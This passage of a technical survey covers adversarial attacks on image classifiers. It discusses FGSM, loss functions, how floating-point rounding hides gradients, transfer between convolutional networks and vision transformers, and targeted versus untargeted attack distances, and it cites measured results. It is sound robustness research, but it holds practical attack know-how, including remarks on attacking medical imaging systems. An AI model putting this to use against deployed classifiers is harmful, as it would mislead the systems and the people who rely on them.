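The weights in the cross-entropy gradient add up to 1 − p_y, so the gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident. FGSM keeps only the signs, so this wouldn't affect FGSM in exact arithmetic, but it can in practice because computers usually store these numbers in 32 bits.

Multiplying all the logits in the example by 10 changes neither the label of any input nor the distances of 0.5 and 0.35, but A now leads B by 20 and C by 35. B's probability is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and A's is so close to 1 that it rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. In Croce and Hein's form of the gradient, the coefficient −1 + p_y then becomes zero, while B's coefficient stays positive. The computed gradient still includes the effect on B's logit but no longer the effect on A's. If raising the first input by one unit lowers B's logit by 1 and A's by 2, B gains on A, so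 the attacker should raise that input, but the computed gradient is negative and the attack lowers it.

If the logits are 100 times larger than in the example, A leads B by 200. B's probability is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to zero because the smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number is about 10⁻⁴⁵. Every entry of the gradient is then zero, so FGSM returns the original image. The attack success rate is 0%, even though the classifier is exactly as fragile as before.

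Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 defence. They ran a 100-step attack with ε = 0.031 on the 0 to 1 scale, first on the original model and then with its logits divided by 10, 100 and 1,000. On the original model, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits alone gave a much more accurate measurement.

Dividing the logits also changes the direction of the step, even when rounding has no effect. In the three-class example, halving them reduces B's weight from 4.5 times C's to 2.1 times, and FGSM then moves towards C and succeeds at ε = 0.4. Two classifiers that predict the same class for every input can therefore give different FGSM results just because one is more confident.

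Targeted steps don't have this problem on confident predictions, because the gradient of the loss for target t gives the true class a weight of p_y, which is close to 1 at the start. The margin loss has no exponentials and always gives its chosen rival full weight. Rescaling the logits doesn't change the signs of its gradient, although Croce and Hein note that an extreme rescaling could in principle still hide the gradient, which their ratio prevents.

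*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) keeps cross-entropy but rescales the logits before every step. The method divides them by the gap between the top two, which it treats as a constant, and multiplies them by a factor that minimizes the rounding error relative to the gradient. An earlier version fixed this factor at 1. In the example, both versions would step towards C.

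### How much the loss matters in tests

Nearly all measurements of how the choice of loss affects an attack come from iterative attacks. They show which losses contain useful information, but the differences between losses may not be the same for a single-step attack. Croce and Hein attacked 43 models that others had trained to resist max-norm attacks. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterative attack that clips the total change to ε after every step, and Auto-PGD, their own version, which adjusts its step size automatically. The table gives the average adversarial accuracy, where lower means a stronger attack.

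| Loss | PGD with momentum | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin loss | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| Difference of logits ratio | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Switching from cross-entropy to a logit loss lowered the average by 4 to 5 points, several times as much as switching to the better search did. On individual models, the ratio loss did up to 21 points better than the margin loss and at most 5 points worse.

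A few models may strongly affect averages like these. Yu and colleagues ran 100-step attacks on 15 CIFAR-10 models with ε = 8/255 on the 0 to 1 scale. Against one defence, neural level sets, the cross-entropy attack reduced accuracy only from 81.30% on clean images to 79.12%, while the margin loss attack reduced it to 40.07%. On the other 14 models, accuracy under the two losses differed by less than 3 points, and cross-entropy was slightly stronger on three of them. It was also slightly stronger on all five of their MNIST models.

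Yu and colleagues' rescaled cross-entropy beat ordinary cross-entropy on all 15 CIFAR-10 models, by 0.6 to 3.2 points on every model except neural level sets. They attribute the improvement to smaller rounding error. That explanation is convincing for neural level sets, but rescaling also changes the mixture of rival classes, as in the three-class example, so some of the smaller gains on the other models may come from a better direction.

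In *Opportunistic Target Selection*, Tariolle and Yger (2026) tested the choice of rival more directly. They ran Square Attack, which changes random square patches of an image and uses only the model's outputs, on photographs from ImageNet, a large dataset with 1,000 classes. The attack fooled ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on 85.0% of images with cross-entropy and 98.7% with the margin loss. With cross-entropy, the attack drifted between classes. When it switched early to targeting the leading rival, its success rate rose to 98.0%.

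With a smaller budget of 10,000 queries, aiming at a random class cut the success rate from 81% to 53%, while aiming from the start at the leading rival on the original image raised it to 96%. An unlikely class with a nearby boundary, like C, is therefore probably unusual on ImageNet, and the leading rival is usually a sensible choice. FGSM takes only one step, so it can't drift, but its gradient mixes the rivals in the same way. Tariolle and Yger expect the effect to be smaller with fewer classes, and on two adversarially trained networks they found no significant benefit from choosing a target.

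The margin loss is now a common choice for this reason. For example, *Robust Federated Inference* (2025) uses it to attack a system that combines the outputs of several models, because this loss concentrates on the two most likely classes.

### What the sign discards

Whatever the loss, the attacker still has to turn its gradient into a step. In the example, the gradient for input 1 is five times as large as for inputs 2 and 3, but FGSM changes all three by the same amount. The gradients for inputs 2 and 3 are small because B and C push in opposite directions there, and taking the sign discards how nearly they cancel.

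Even so, the sign is hard to beat in one step. If we scale the raw gradient so that its largest entry is 0.4, the four changes are 0.40, 0.08, −0.08 and 0.29. A's lead over B then falls only to 1.15, versus 0.4 after the sign step, because three of the four changes are smaller than the permitted 0.4. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier experiments by Agarwal and colleagues in which the sign also clearly outperformed the raw gradient in FGSM.

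Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, object that the sign points the step away from the direction in which the loss rises fastest per unit of Euclidean distance. For a gradient g with n non-zero entries, the angle θ between the two satisfies

cos θ = ‖g‖₁ / (√n ‖g‖₂),

where ‖g‖₂ is the Euclidean length. It is zero only if all the entries have the same size. In the example it is 33°, and for a long gradient whose entries follow a bell curve it is about 37°.

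Their first remedy scales the raw gradient to the same Euclidean length as the sign step and clips any entries that exceed the cap. The second chooses the scale from the sizes of the gradient's entries, so the attacker can trade step size against accuracy of direction. In an iterative attack, the early steps are much smaller than ε, so little clipping occurs and the more accurate direction helps. But a one-step attack uses the whole cap at once. In the example, the first remedy leaves A ahead of B by 0.95 at ε = 0.4, which is still worse than the sign step.

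Cheng and colleagues' evidence is about transfer, in which an attacker makes the images on one network and uses them on another. They report that their methods improved untargeted transfer by an average of 11.3% against ordinary networks and 7.0% against defended ones, with a maximum of 27.5%. These gains are useful, but they don't show that the sign is a poor choice for one full step against the network that supplied the gradient.

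Yang and colleagues found another reason raw gradients do badly in iterative attacks. PGD clips the perturbation after every step, which erases the differences in size that the raw gradient is meant to preserve. Their method keeps an unclipped running total of the perturbation and clips only the copy fed to the network. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model with ε = 8/255, adversarial accuracy after seven steps was 43.19% with signs, 44.54% with raw gradients and ordinary clipping, and 42.88% with the unclipped total.

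After the first of those steps, the sign attack was the weakest of the three, at 65.51% against 58.74% and 55.65%. This is weak evidence about FGSM, because the sign attack started from a random point and the others from the original image, and Yang and colleagues had tuned the step sizes separately for each method. Across the 12 models in their main comparison, seven of which they attacked at two values of ε, their method's advantage over PGD was never more than 1.2 points, though the survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes it as consistently better.

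Discarding the sizes of the gradient's entries can even help an attacker. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) compares CIFAR-10 classifiers trained by reinforcement learning with conventionally trained ones. Under attacks that use the full gradient with a Euclidean cap, the classifiers trained by reinforcement learning were much more accurate. Under sign-based attacks with a max-norm cap, the gap in accuracy never exceeded 4 points. The attacks differ in their cap as well as their step, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the sign, but it suggests that the signs may remain useful when the sizes do not.

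## Inception v3 on ImageNet: one step against the same network and against others

In a deep network, a larger step doesn't always fool more images, so its effect has to be measured. The best-known early measurements, from 2016, used Inception v3, a Google image classifier that succeeded GoogLeNet. It picks the right label out of 1,000 for about 78% of the photographs in ImageNet's validation set. The step size, ε, is always given here on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

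### Accuracy halves, then stops falling

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, attacked all 50,000 validation photographs with values of ε from 2 to 128. At ε = 2, a change of less than 1% of the pixel range, FGSM halved the network's top-1 accuracy (the share of images for which the right class scores highest) and cut its top-5 accuracy (the share for which the right class is among the five highest) by about 40%. Accuracy then stayed roughly level up to ε = 32 before falling slowly, nearing zero at 128.

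"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale", the other 2016 paper by Kurakin and colleagues, gives exact top-1 accuracies for ordinary Inception v3 networks under four attacks. The two iterative attacks change pixel values by one level per step, within the same cap, and take 20 steps at ε = 16.

| Attack | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.8% | 40.7% | 39.0% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
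| Least-likely-class step | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Untargeted iteration | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Iteration towards the least likely class | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

The FGSM figures come from a network trained for 90,000 steps, and the others from networks trained for about 140,000 to 150,000.

In the first row, a step of 16 lowered accuracy by only 4 points more than a step of 2. A linear classifier would not produce this result, because its margins shrink in proportion to ε, so the larger step should fool many images that survived the smaller one.

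In the last row of the table, iterating towards the least likely class with changes of at most 8 left fewer than 2% of the images with the right label. Nearly every photograph therefore has a wrongly labelled neighbour within that cap, so distance from the decision boundary doesn't explain why some images survive FGSM. FGSM misses these neighbours because its one direction doesn't lead to them.

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) moved a photograph of an anemone fish along the gradient of the VGG-16 network and along a random direction at right angles to it, and plotted the labels that five networks gave it. Moving the image against the gradient at first made the right class more probable, but then it also took the image out of its class, and much sooner than the random direction did. Liu and colleagues explain that the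 loss is curved, so the gradient points in a quite different direction at larger distortions and the starting gradient soon stops being a reliable guide.

So after the first few levels, FGSM is following out-of-date directions, and the extra distance helps the attack on some images but undoes it on others. In the second row of the table, accuracy under the least-likely-class step rose by 2.3 points between ε = 8 and ε = 16, so at least 2.3% of the images were misclassified after the smaller step but classified correctly after the larger one.

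The final fall to zero has a different cause. Kurakin and colleagues point out that at the highest values of ε the noise makes the pictures unrecognisable to people too, so errors at ε = 128 are not evidence of a weakness peculiar to the network. They kept ε at 16 or below in the rest of their tests, and at those values a person sees slight noise at most.

### From accuracy to success rate

The accuracy of the network in the FGSM row fell from 76.8% to 36.7% at ε = 16. If the attack corrected none of the network's original mistakes, its success rate is 1 − 0.367/0.768, or 52.2%, compared with an error rate of 63.3%.

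The success rate is somewhat uncertain because the attack may have accidentally corrected some of the 23.2% of images that the network misclassified at the start. If it corrected one in ten of them, they would account for 2.3 points of the final accuracy. That would leave 34.4 points for images classified correctly both before and after the attack, and the success rate would be 55.2%. Such corrections are probably rare with FGSM, which pushes misclassified images further from the right answer.

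The least-likely-class step doesn't use the true label, so it is more likely to turn a wrong prediction into a correct one. The second column below is therefore more likely than the first to be an underestimate.

| ε | FGSM success rate | Least-likely-class step success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47.0% | 60.7% |
| 4 | 49.2% | 65.3% |
| 8 | 50.7% | 65.3% |
| 16 | 52.2% | 62.4% |

### Many errors are near misses

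ImageNet has many classes that look alike, such as breeds of dog. FGSM gives the most weight to the wrong classes with the highest probability, which for a well-trained network are usually the look-alikes. Kurakin and colleagues complain that untargeted attacks can therefore produce uninteresting mistakes, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another. They designed the iterative least-likely-class attack to produce more striking mistakes, such as labelling a dog as an aeroplane, although a success rate counts both kinds equally.

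The gap between top-1 and top-5 error indicates how common near misses are, where the right class is in the top five but not first. When Kurakin and colleagues attacked one Inception v3 network at ε = 16, FGSM produced a top-1 error of 65% and a top-5 error of 46%, so 19% of the images were near misses. Untargeted iteration against the same network produced errors of 78% and 76%, leaving only 2% as near misses. Many steps usually push the right class further down the list than a single step does.

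This evidence is indirect. An ordinary Inception v3 has a top-1 error of about 22% and a top-5 error of about 6% on clean images, so many of the near misses under FGSM were probably misclassified before the attack. A high rank for the right class also doesn't prove that the predicted class resembles it. The sled dogs are a plausible example, but neither 2016 paper reports how often the wrong label is similar to the right one.

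### Why did aiming at the least likely class work better?

The least-likely-class step had a success rate 10 to 16 points higher than FGSM's. The difference between the iterative attacks was larger. At ε = 16, across four Inception networks, iterating towards the least likely class produced error rates of 99% to 100%, compared with 73% to 79% for untargeted iteration.

This is odd because a perfect untargeted search could never do worse than a targeted one. The least likely class should also be a poor target, since aiming at a random class sharply reduced the success rate in Tariolle and Yger's ImageNet tests.

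Part of the one-step gap comes from comparing different networks. At ε = 16, FGSM caused error rates of 65% and 66% on two fully trained copies of Inception v3, while the least-likely-class step caused 70.5% on another. These figures reduce the difference from 7 points to about 5. The two FGSM rates come from only 1,000 images each, so each could be off by about 3 points.

Different training can't explain the iterative gap, because both attacks ran against networks with the same clean accuracy. After untargeted iteration at ε = 16, top-1 accuracy was 25.9% and top-5 accuracy was 28.8%, so about 90% of the images that kept the right class in the top five kept it in first place. The attack seems to have barely worked on these images.

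Label smoothing could produce this pattern. It sets the target probability for the true class slightly below 1, typically at 0.9, and divides the rest among the other classes. With a target of 0.9, the derivative of the loss with respect to the true class's logit is p_y − 0.9 instead of p_y − 1. This derivative is positive once the network gives the true class a probability above 0.9, so raising the loss also raises that class's logit. The attack could thus move confidently classified images further from being misclassified. Targeting the least likely class avoids the problem, because that class starts with almost no probability and the attack raises it.

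In "Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale", Kurakin and colleagues define the attacker's loss as the cost function used for training, and they say that Inception v3 training includes label smoothing by default. However, the physical-world paper defines the loss as the plain negative logarithm of the true class's probability, and untargeted iteration stalled there too. Neither paper tests whether label smoothing caused the stalling, so that explanation is only a conjecture.

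Later results suggest that something in this set-up was at fault, rather than untargeted attacks themselves. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran a plain iterative untargeted attack against a ResNet-50 at the same ε of 16. It fooled the network on 99.6% of images in only ten steps.

*Gray-box Adversarial Training* (Vivek, Mopuri and Babu, 2018) reports the opposite result to the 2016 figures for one-step attacks. Over a wide range of ε, FGSM reduced accuracy more than a step towards the least likely class or a random class. This held on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), CIFAR-10 and MNIST, both for ordinary networks and for networks trained on any of the three kinds of adversarial image.

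The two experiments differ in more than their data. Vivek and colleagues used residual networks for the photographs and LeNet, a small convolutional network, for the digits. They saved copies of each network throughout training, made adversarial images on every copy, and tested them all on the best one, so most of the images didn't come from the network under attack. The comparison is therefore largely about transfer between earlier and later versions of a network, which may favour FGSM. The number of classes may matter too, since the least likely class ranks tenth when there are ten classes and 1,000th on ImageNet.

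In Vivek and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, accuracy doesn't level off as it did on ImageNet. With images from whichever saved copy did the most damage at each ε, the ordinary network's accuracy fell from 20.8% at ε = 2 to 4.8% at ε = 16. The plateau, like the advantage of targeting the least likely class, is a finding about Inception v3 on ImageNet and not a general property of one-step attacks.

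### From one network to another

Kurakin and colleagues tested how well adversarial images transfer between four networks. Two were copies of Inception v3 that started from different random weights, the third was a version of it with a different activation function, and the fourth was the newer Inception v4. For each network, they made adversarial images from 1,000 photographs at ε = 16 and tested them on the other three.

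| Attack | Error on the network that supplied the gradient | Transfer rate of successful images | Error on other networks, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 62–70% | 47–59% | 45–55% |
| Untargeted iteration | 73–79% | 30–46% | 40–51% |
| Iteration towards the least likely class | 99–100% | 9–15% | 27–35% |

The transfer rate covers only images that the first network classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. The less often an attack fooled the first network, the higher its transfer rate was. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks overfit, following one network's gradient so closely that they exploit details of its weights other networks don't share.

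FGSM's advantage looks smaller in the last column. Untargeted iteration loses more of its successful images in transfer, but it starts with more of them, so the error rate it caused on a second network was only 1 to 10 points lower than FGSM's. The transfer rate matters most to an attacker who tests images on a substitute network and submits only those that work, while an attacker who submits every image gains much less from choosing FGSM.

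A larger step also helps more in transfer than against the original network. When Kurakin and colleagues raised ε from 8 to 16, the number of images that fooled the original network grew by less than 1%, but the number that also fooled a second network grew by more than 20%. The plateau is therefore no reason to keep ε small when the target is a different network.

Photographs of printed images support the overfitting explanation. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images and photographed them with a phone, using ε = 16 and 102 randomly chosen images per attack. Among the images that had fooled the network before printing, it correctly classified the photographs of 12.5% of those made with FGSM, 40.4% of those from untargeted iteration and 72.2% of those from iteration towards the least likely class. The attacks rank in the same order as for transfer, although the network hadn't changed.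 Finely adjusted perturbations seem to fail easily when either the network or the image changes.

Transfer rates also depend on which images are counted. Kurakin and colleagues required the first network to classify the clean image correctly, but did not require this of the second network. Some of the 9% to 15% may therefore be images that the second network would have misclassified without the attack. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) argues that transfer tests should count only images that the target network classifies correctly before the attack.

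### Why wrong labels transfer and chosen labels rarely do

Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by using 100 ImageNet photographs that all five of their networks classified correctly. The networks were three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. Untargeted images made by an optimisation attack on one network fooled a different network 61% to 95% of the time. Images made by a single step along the raw gradient did so 75% to 93% of the time. These rates are higher than those for Inception, but the perturbations were also larger, with a root-mean-square change of about 23 levels per pixel value, compared with at most 16 for a step with an ε of 16.

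For targeted images, Liu and colleagues chose labels very different from the true ones. The optimisation attack always produced the chosen label on the network it used, but another network gave that label to at most 4% of the images, and larger distortions didn't increase this share.

Their plots of the anemone fish suggest an explanation. The region around the original photograph that each network labeled correctly was small, and its boundary was in almost the same place for all five networks. An image that leaves this region in one network therefore usually leaves it in the others. The networks agreed less beyond the boundary. The first wrong label along the gradient was "orange" for all three ResNets, but farther out even the ResNets gave different labels. A targeted attack transfers only if both networks give the image the same wrong label, whereas an untargeted attack just has to move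 it across the shared boundary.

The plots also showed that moving in a single direction reaches few labels. In the plane containing VGG-16's gradient and the random direction, each network gave between 9 and 21 of the 1,000 possible labels, so most labels an attacker might choose as a target don't appear there. The plots cover only one photograph, but they are consistent with the rates that Liu and colleagues measured on all 100.

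They also found that the gradients of different networks were almost at right angles to each other. This conflicts with Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of transfer, in which different models learn similar weights and so share their adversarial directions, but the conflict is smaller than it looks because nearly perpendicular gradients can still share enough for an attack to transfer. If c is the cosine of the angle between a step and another network's gradient, then in n dimensions the step moves that network's loss about c√n times as far as random noise of the same length, as long as the loss is close to linear. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, n is 150,528 and √n is about 388, so a cosine of only 0.05 would make the step about 19 times as effective as noise.

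Liu and colleagues tried to make chosen labels transfer by attacking four networks at once and testing the images on a fifth. The fifth network gave the chosen label to between 11% and 46% of the images, which had a distortion of about 30 levels. Untargeted images made the same way needed only about 17 levels, and the fifth network classified at most 6% of them correctly. A single gradient step on the combined networks didn't improve targeted transfer, so the benefit required a longer search.

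The same difference appeared on Clarifai, a commercial image classification service whose training data and models the researchers did not know. Of the targeted images made on VGG-16 alone, 57% received labels unrelated to the picture, but only 2% received a label close to the chosen one. For images made on the combined networks, the figures were 76% and 18%. Clarifai uses its own set of labels, so Liu and colleagues judged the matches by eye.

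### Transfer in 2025 and 2026

One-step attacks are no longer the best choice against an unknown network, although Kurakin and colleagues concluded in 2016 that they were. Wang and colleagues compared more than a hundred transfer attacks under the same conditions, using 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, ε = 16 and, for most attacks, gradients from ResNet-50. The table gives the rates for a few of these attacks on two convolutional networks (VGG-16 and Inception v3) and two vision transformers (ViT and Swin).

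| Attack | Goal | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Any wrong label | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Plain iteration | Any wrong label | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| Iteration with momentum | Any wrong label | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| L2T | Any wrong label | 95.1% | 90.7% | 63.2% | 86.4% |
| OPS | Any wrong label | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% |
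| L2T | Chosen label | 80.5% | 79.4% | 41.5% | 84.3% |
| OPS | Chosen label | 19.7% | 27.3% | 13.0% | 24.8% |

FGSM still transfers better than plain iteration to all seven of the other ordinary networks in the comparison, but adding momentum to the iteration is enough to reverse this result. An attack with momentum keeps a running total of past gradients and steps along that total, so the network's quirks at any one point affect the direction less. L2T and OPS compute gradients for many altered versions of the image. L2T learns which combination of transformations to use at each step, and OPS combines transformations with random perturbations. These methods reduce overfitting to the source network, as the 2016 explanation predicts, but they need far more computation than FGSM's single gradient.

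These rates include any images that the target network already got wrong, because Wang and colleagues' formula doesn't exclude them. This probably matters most for the adversarially trained network in their comparison. Its error rate was 40.0% under FGSM, 39.7% under plain iteration and 40.6% under iteration with momentum. Because the attacks are so different, these similar rates suggest that the network was already making most of these errors before the attack.

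Chosen labels can now transfer between ordinary networks, although they almost never did from a single network in 2016. Success depends heavily on the method. OPS was excellent at producing wrong labels but produced the chosen one on Inception v3 only 27.3% of the time. L2T's success rate fell much less when the label was chosen, and barely fell on Swin. The comparison favors targeted attacks, which ran for 300 iterations, while untargeted attacks ran for 10. An older targeted method that only raises the target's logit succeeded 22.8% of the time on VGG-16 and 2.4% on ViT.

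*Towards Transferable Targeted Attack* (Li, 2020) gives another reason why targeted images are hard to transfer. The gradient shrinks as the attack proceeds, so with momentum, each new perturbation becomes too similar to the last. This applies only to iterative attacks, whereas the small number of labels available in any one direction also limits single-step attacks.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

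Convolutional networks slide small filters across an image, while vision transformers divide it into patches and combine information from all of them. This difference makes transfer harder, at least from convolutional networks to transformers. Wang and colleagues' FGSM images from ResNet-50 fooled the other three convolutional networks 33% to 55% of the time, but the four transformers only 12% to 19%. With OPS, the gap almost disappeared, with rates of about 99% for the convolutional networks and 91% to 97% for the transformers.

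*Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, a 2025 paper on making untargeted attacks transfer, reports that every method it tested transferred much better from a vision transformer to Inception v3 than in the opposite direction. It attributes such differences to the way the two kinds of network extract information. Wang and colleagues' results also suggest that transfer from transformers is easier. Token gradient regularisation, an attack designed for transformers, fooled VGG-16 with 80.3% of its images and Inception v3 with 61.4%, about the same range as for other transformers.

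The convolutional targets may be more fragile, so these results don't show that transformers supply better perturbations. FGSM images made on ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16 54.6% of the time but ResNet-50 itself only 49.2%, so a transfer rate depends on the target's weaknesses as well as on the attack. A network's training can matter as much as its design. Wang and colleagues note that newer published ResNet weights, trained with stronger data augmentation, are more robust than the old ones.

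Transfer within each family also varies. On medical images, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports success rates of 91.1% to 93.4% from one vision transformer to another, compared with 72% to 82.4% between convolutional networks. Among the convolutional networks, the rate depended on both the source and the target network. An attacker who knows only that a medical system uses a vision transformer may therefore need only a different transformer to attack it.

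## Leaving a class versus reaching a chosen one: the measured difference

Attacks aimed at a chosen label often fail to produce that label on an unfamiliar network. Even an attacker with full access to the network needs a larger perturbation or succeeds less often when aiming for one particular label. These are separate effects, because a search with many small steps can often reach a class that a single step misses at every size.

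### The nearest rival and the chosen rival

Let dᵢ be the size of the smallest change that gives an image the wrong label i. An untargeted attack needs a change of only min dᵢ, the smallest of these sizes, while an attack with target t needs d_t. The ratio d_t / min dᵢ is therefore at least 1, and it equals 1 only if no other wrong class is nearer than the target.

Adding classes raises this ratio only if the distances are unequal. Suppose they are spread at random between 1 and 3. With nine other classes, the nearest is at 1.2 on average, a random one at 2 and the farthest at 2.8. With 999, the nearest is at about 1 and the farthest at about 3. Going from 10 classes to 1,000 therefore raises the ratio of the average target's distance to the untargeted minimum only from 1.7 to 2.0, and the ratio for the farthest target from 2.3 to 3.0. Widening the spread has a larger effect. If the distances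 run from 1 to 9, the ratio is 2.8 for an average target and 4.6 for the farthest, even with only nine other classes.

Some target classes are much harder to reach than others. The single-pixel attack in *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (2017) turned cats into dogs much more easily than into automobiles. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports a targeted transfer attack on CIFAR-100 that made a ResNet output "bicycle" 95.3% of the time but "road" only 14.6% of the time. Against a vision transformer, the rates were 97.4% and 93.1%. These rates don't measure distance, but they suggest that a target's difficulty depends on the network as well as on the class.

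A targeted attack also has to lift its target above every other class, not just above the true one. Take a classifier with a single input x, starting at 0, and three logits:

A: 0, B: x − 1, C: 2x − 4.

The label is A up to x = 1, B from 1 to 3, and C beyond 3. C's score passes A's at x = 2, but B's is higher than both there, so an attacker who wants C must go past x = 3. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the same obstacle in a defence that attacks an adversarial image again to recover its original label. When the first attack had aimed at a low-ranking class, the defence sometimes failed because other classes lay between the image and its original class.

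*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) points out that an attack on a deep network gives only an upper limit on each of these distances. A measured ratio can therefore be too high if the targeted search was poor, or too low if the untargeted search was poor.

### Easy, average and hard targets

Carlini and Wagner measured the spread in 2016 by attacking each image in three ways. In the average case they drew the target at random from the wrong classes. In the other two cases they attacked every wrong class and kept either the easiest or the hardest. The easiest case is what an untargeted attack tries to find. Their own iterative attacks always reached the target, with these average distances on the 0 to 1 scale:

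| Data | Distance | Easiest | Average | Hardest | Average ÷ easiest | Hardest ÷ easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Euclidean | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| ImageNet | Euclidean | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 | 3.0 | 6.9 |
| MNIST | Max norm | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Max norm | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
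| ImageNet | Max norm | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

MNIST and CIFAR-10 both have ten classes, but their ratios differ, so the number of classes can't fully explain the ratios. The measure of distance also matters. When Carlini and Wagner measured distance by the number of changed pixels instead, an ImageNet photograph needed 48 changed pixels for the easiest target class, 410 for an average one and 5,200 for the hardest.

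Some of these ratios are less certain than they look. The CIFAR-10 network misclassified 20% of the clean images, which need no change in the easiest case. If the average of 0.17 includes those zeros, the average for the other images is about 0.21, and the ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. On ImageNet, the max-norm distance of 0.004 is a single level on the 0 to 255 scale. Carlini and Wagner rounded every result to a valid image, so they couldn't have recorded a smaller non-zero change, and the true ratio may exceed 1.5. They also sampled only 100 of the ImageNet classes when looking for the easiest and hardest, which may have missed both extremes. (Their results table calls these two columns "untargeted" and "least likely", so it isn't entirely clear how they chose the targets.)

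*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) compares untargeted and targeted versions of Carlini and Wagner's Euclidean attack and of its own Boundary Attack. The Boundary Attack starts from an image that already has the desired label and moves it along the decision boundary towards the original. In the targeted versions, the target was the next class in the list for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and a random class for ImageNet. The table compares the median MSEs. The square root of each MSE ratio is the ratio of the perturbations' lengths.

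| Network | Attack | Targeted ÷ untargeted, MSE | Targeted ÷ untargeted, length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | Carlini and Wagner | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| MNIST network | Boundary | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10 network | Carlini and Wagner | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10 network | Boundary | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| VGG-19 on ImageNet | Carlini and Wagner | 10 | 3.2 |
| VGG-19 on ImageNet | Boundary | 34 | 5.8 |

The two attacks' results differ most on VGG-19, where the attacks found different distances in both the targeted and the untargeted searches. DeepFool, which Brendel and colleagues also tested, found a smaller untargeted change there than either attack. Dividing the best targeted result by DeepFool's gives a length ratio of about 5.5. A better targeted search might lower this ratio again, but leaving a class on ImageNet clearly takes a much smaller change than reaching a random one.

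### The same pictures at four resolutions

MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet differ in image size, subject and number of classes, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one factor. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) varied only image size. They shrank high-resolution photographs to 64×64, 128×128, 256×256 and 400×400 pixels and trained separate networks at each size.

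The experiments used three datasets. VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, and Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of dishes in 30 classes. ResynthDB has 17,411 AI-generated pictures, which the classifier must sort by which of ten image generators made them. Four kinds of network were trained for each dataset at each of four sizes: MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-50 and a small classifier on top of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and their captions. Each kind was prepared in four ways: ordinary training, adversarial training, JPEG compression of the input, and denoising of the input. This makes 64 networks per dataset and 192 in all.

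The attack was iterative, with a cap too loose to matter, and stopped as soon as the label changed. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues recorded the MSE for each image and then found the MSE within which the attack succeeded on 90% of the images. For the most robust network at each size, these were the untargeted results, in millionths on the 0 to 1 scale:

| Dataset | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
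| VegSeed | 667 | 100 | 73.6 | 43.2 |
| Food-30 | 315 | 149 | 86.5 | 56.6 |
| ResynthDB | 71.1 | 37.5 | 6.48 | 3.28 |

On VegSeed, the typical change per value fell from 6.6 to 1.7 levels on the 0 to 255 scale. Part of this fall comes from a change of network, because an EfficientNet was the most robust at 64 pixels and a ResNet-50 at the other sizes. The MSE fell by a factor of 15 when the most robust network was picked at each size, but by a factor of 5.6 for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 alone. On ResynthDB, picking the most robust network makes the fall look smaller. The adversarially trained MobileNet was the most robust at 64 pixels, but its MSE then fell by a factor of about 340, and other networks became the most robust.

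The Euclidean length of the whole perturbation grew by a factor of 1.3 to 2.6, because a 400 × 400 colour image has 39 times as many values as a 64 × 64 one, while the MSE fell by a factor of only 6 to 22. The larger images are therefore more fragile only in the sense that each value needs to change less. This fall in MSE lies between two earlier findings. If the weights shrink with input size as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues describe, the length should stay constant and the MSE should fall by the full factor of 39. In Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits, the MSE hardly changed.

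The CLIP classifier resizes every picture to 224 × 224, but its MSE on VegSeed, with ordinary training, still fell tenfold from the smallest pictures to the largest. The number of inputs the network receives therefore can't be the only cause. Larger pictures contain finer detail and give the attacker more values to set, and either may explain the fall.

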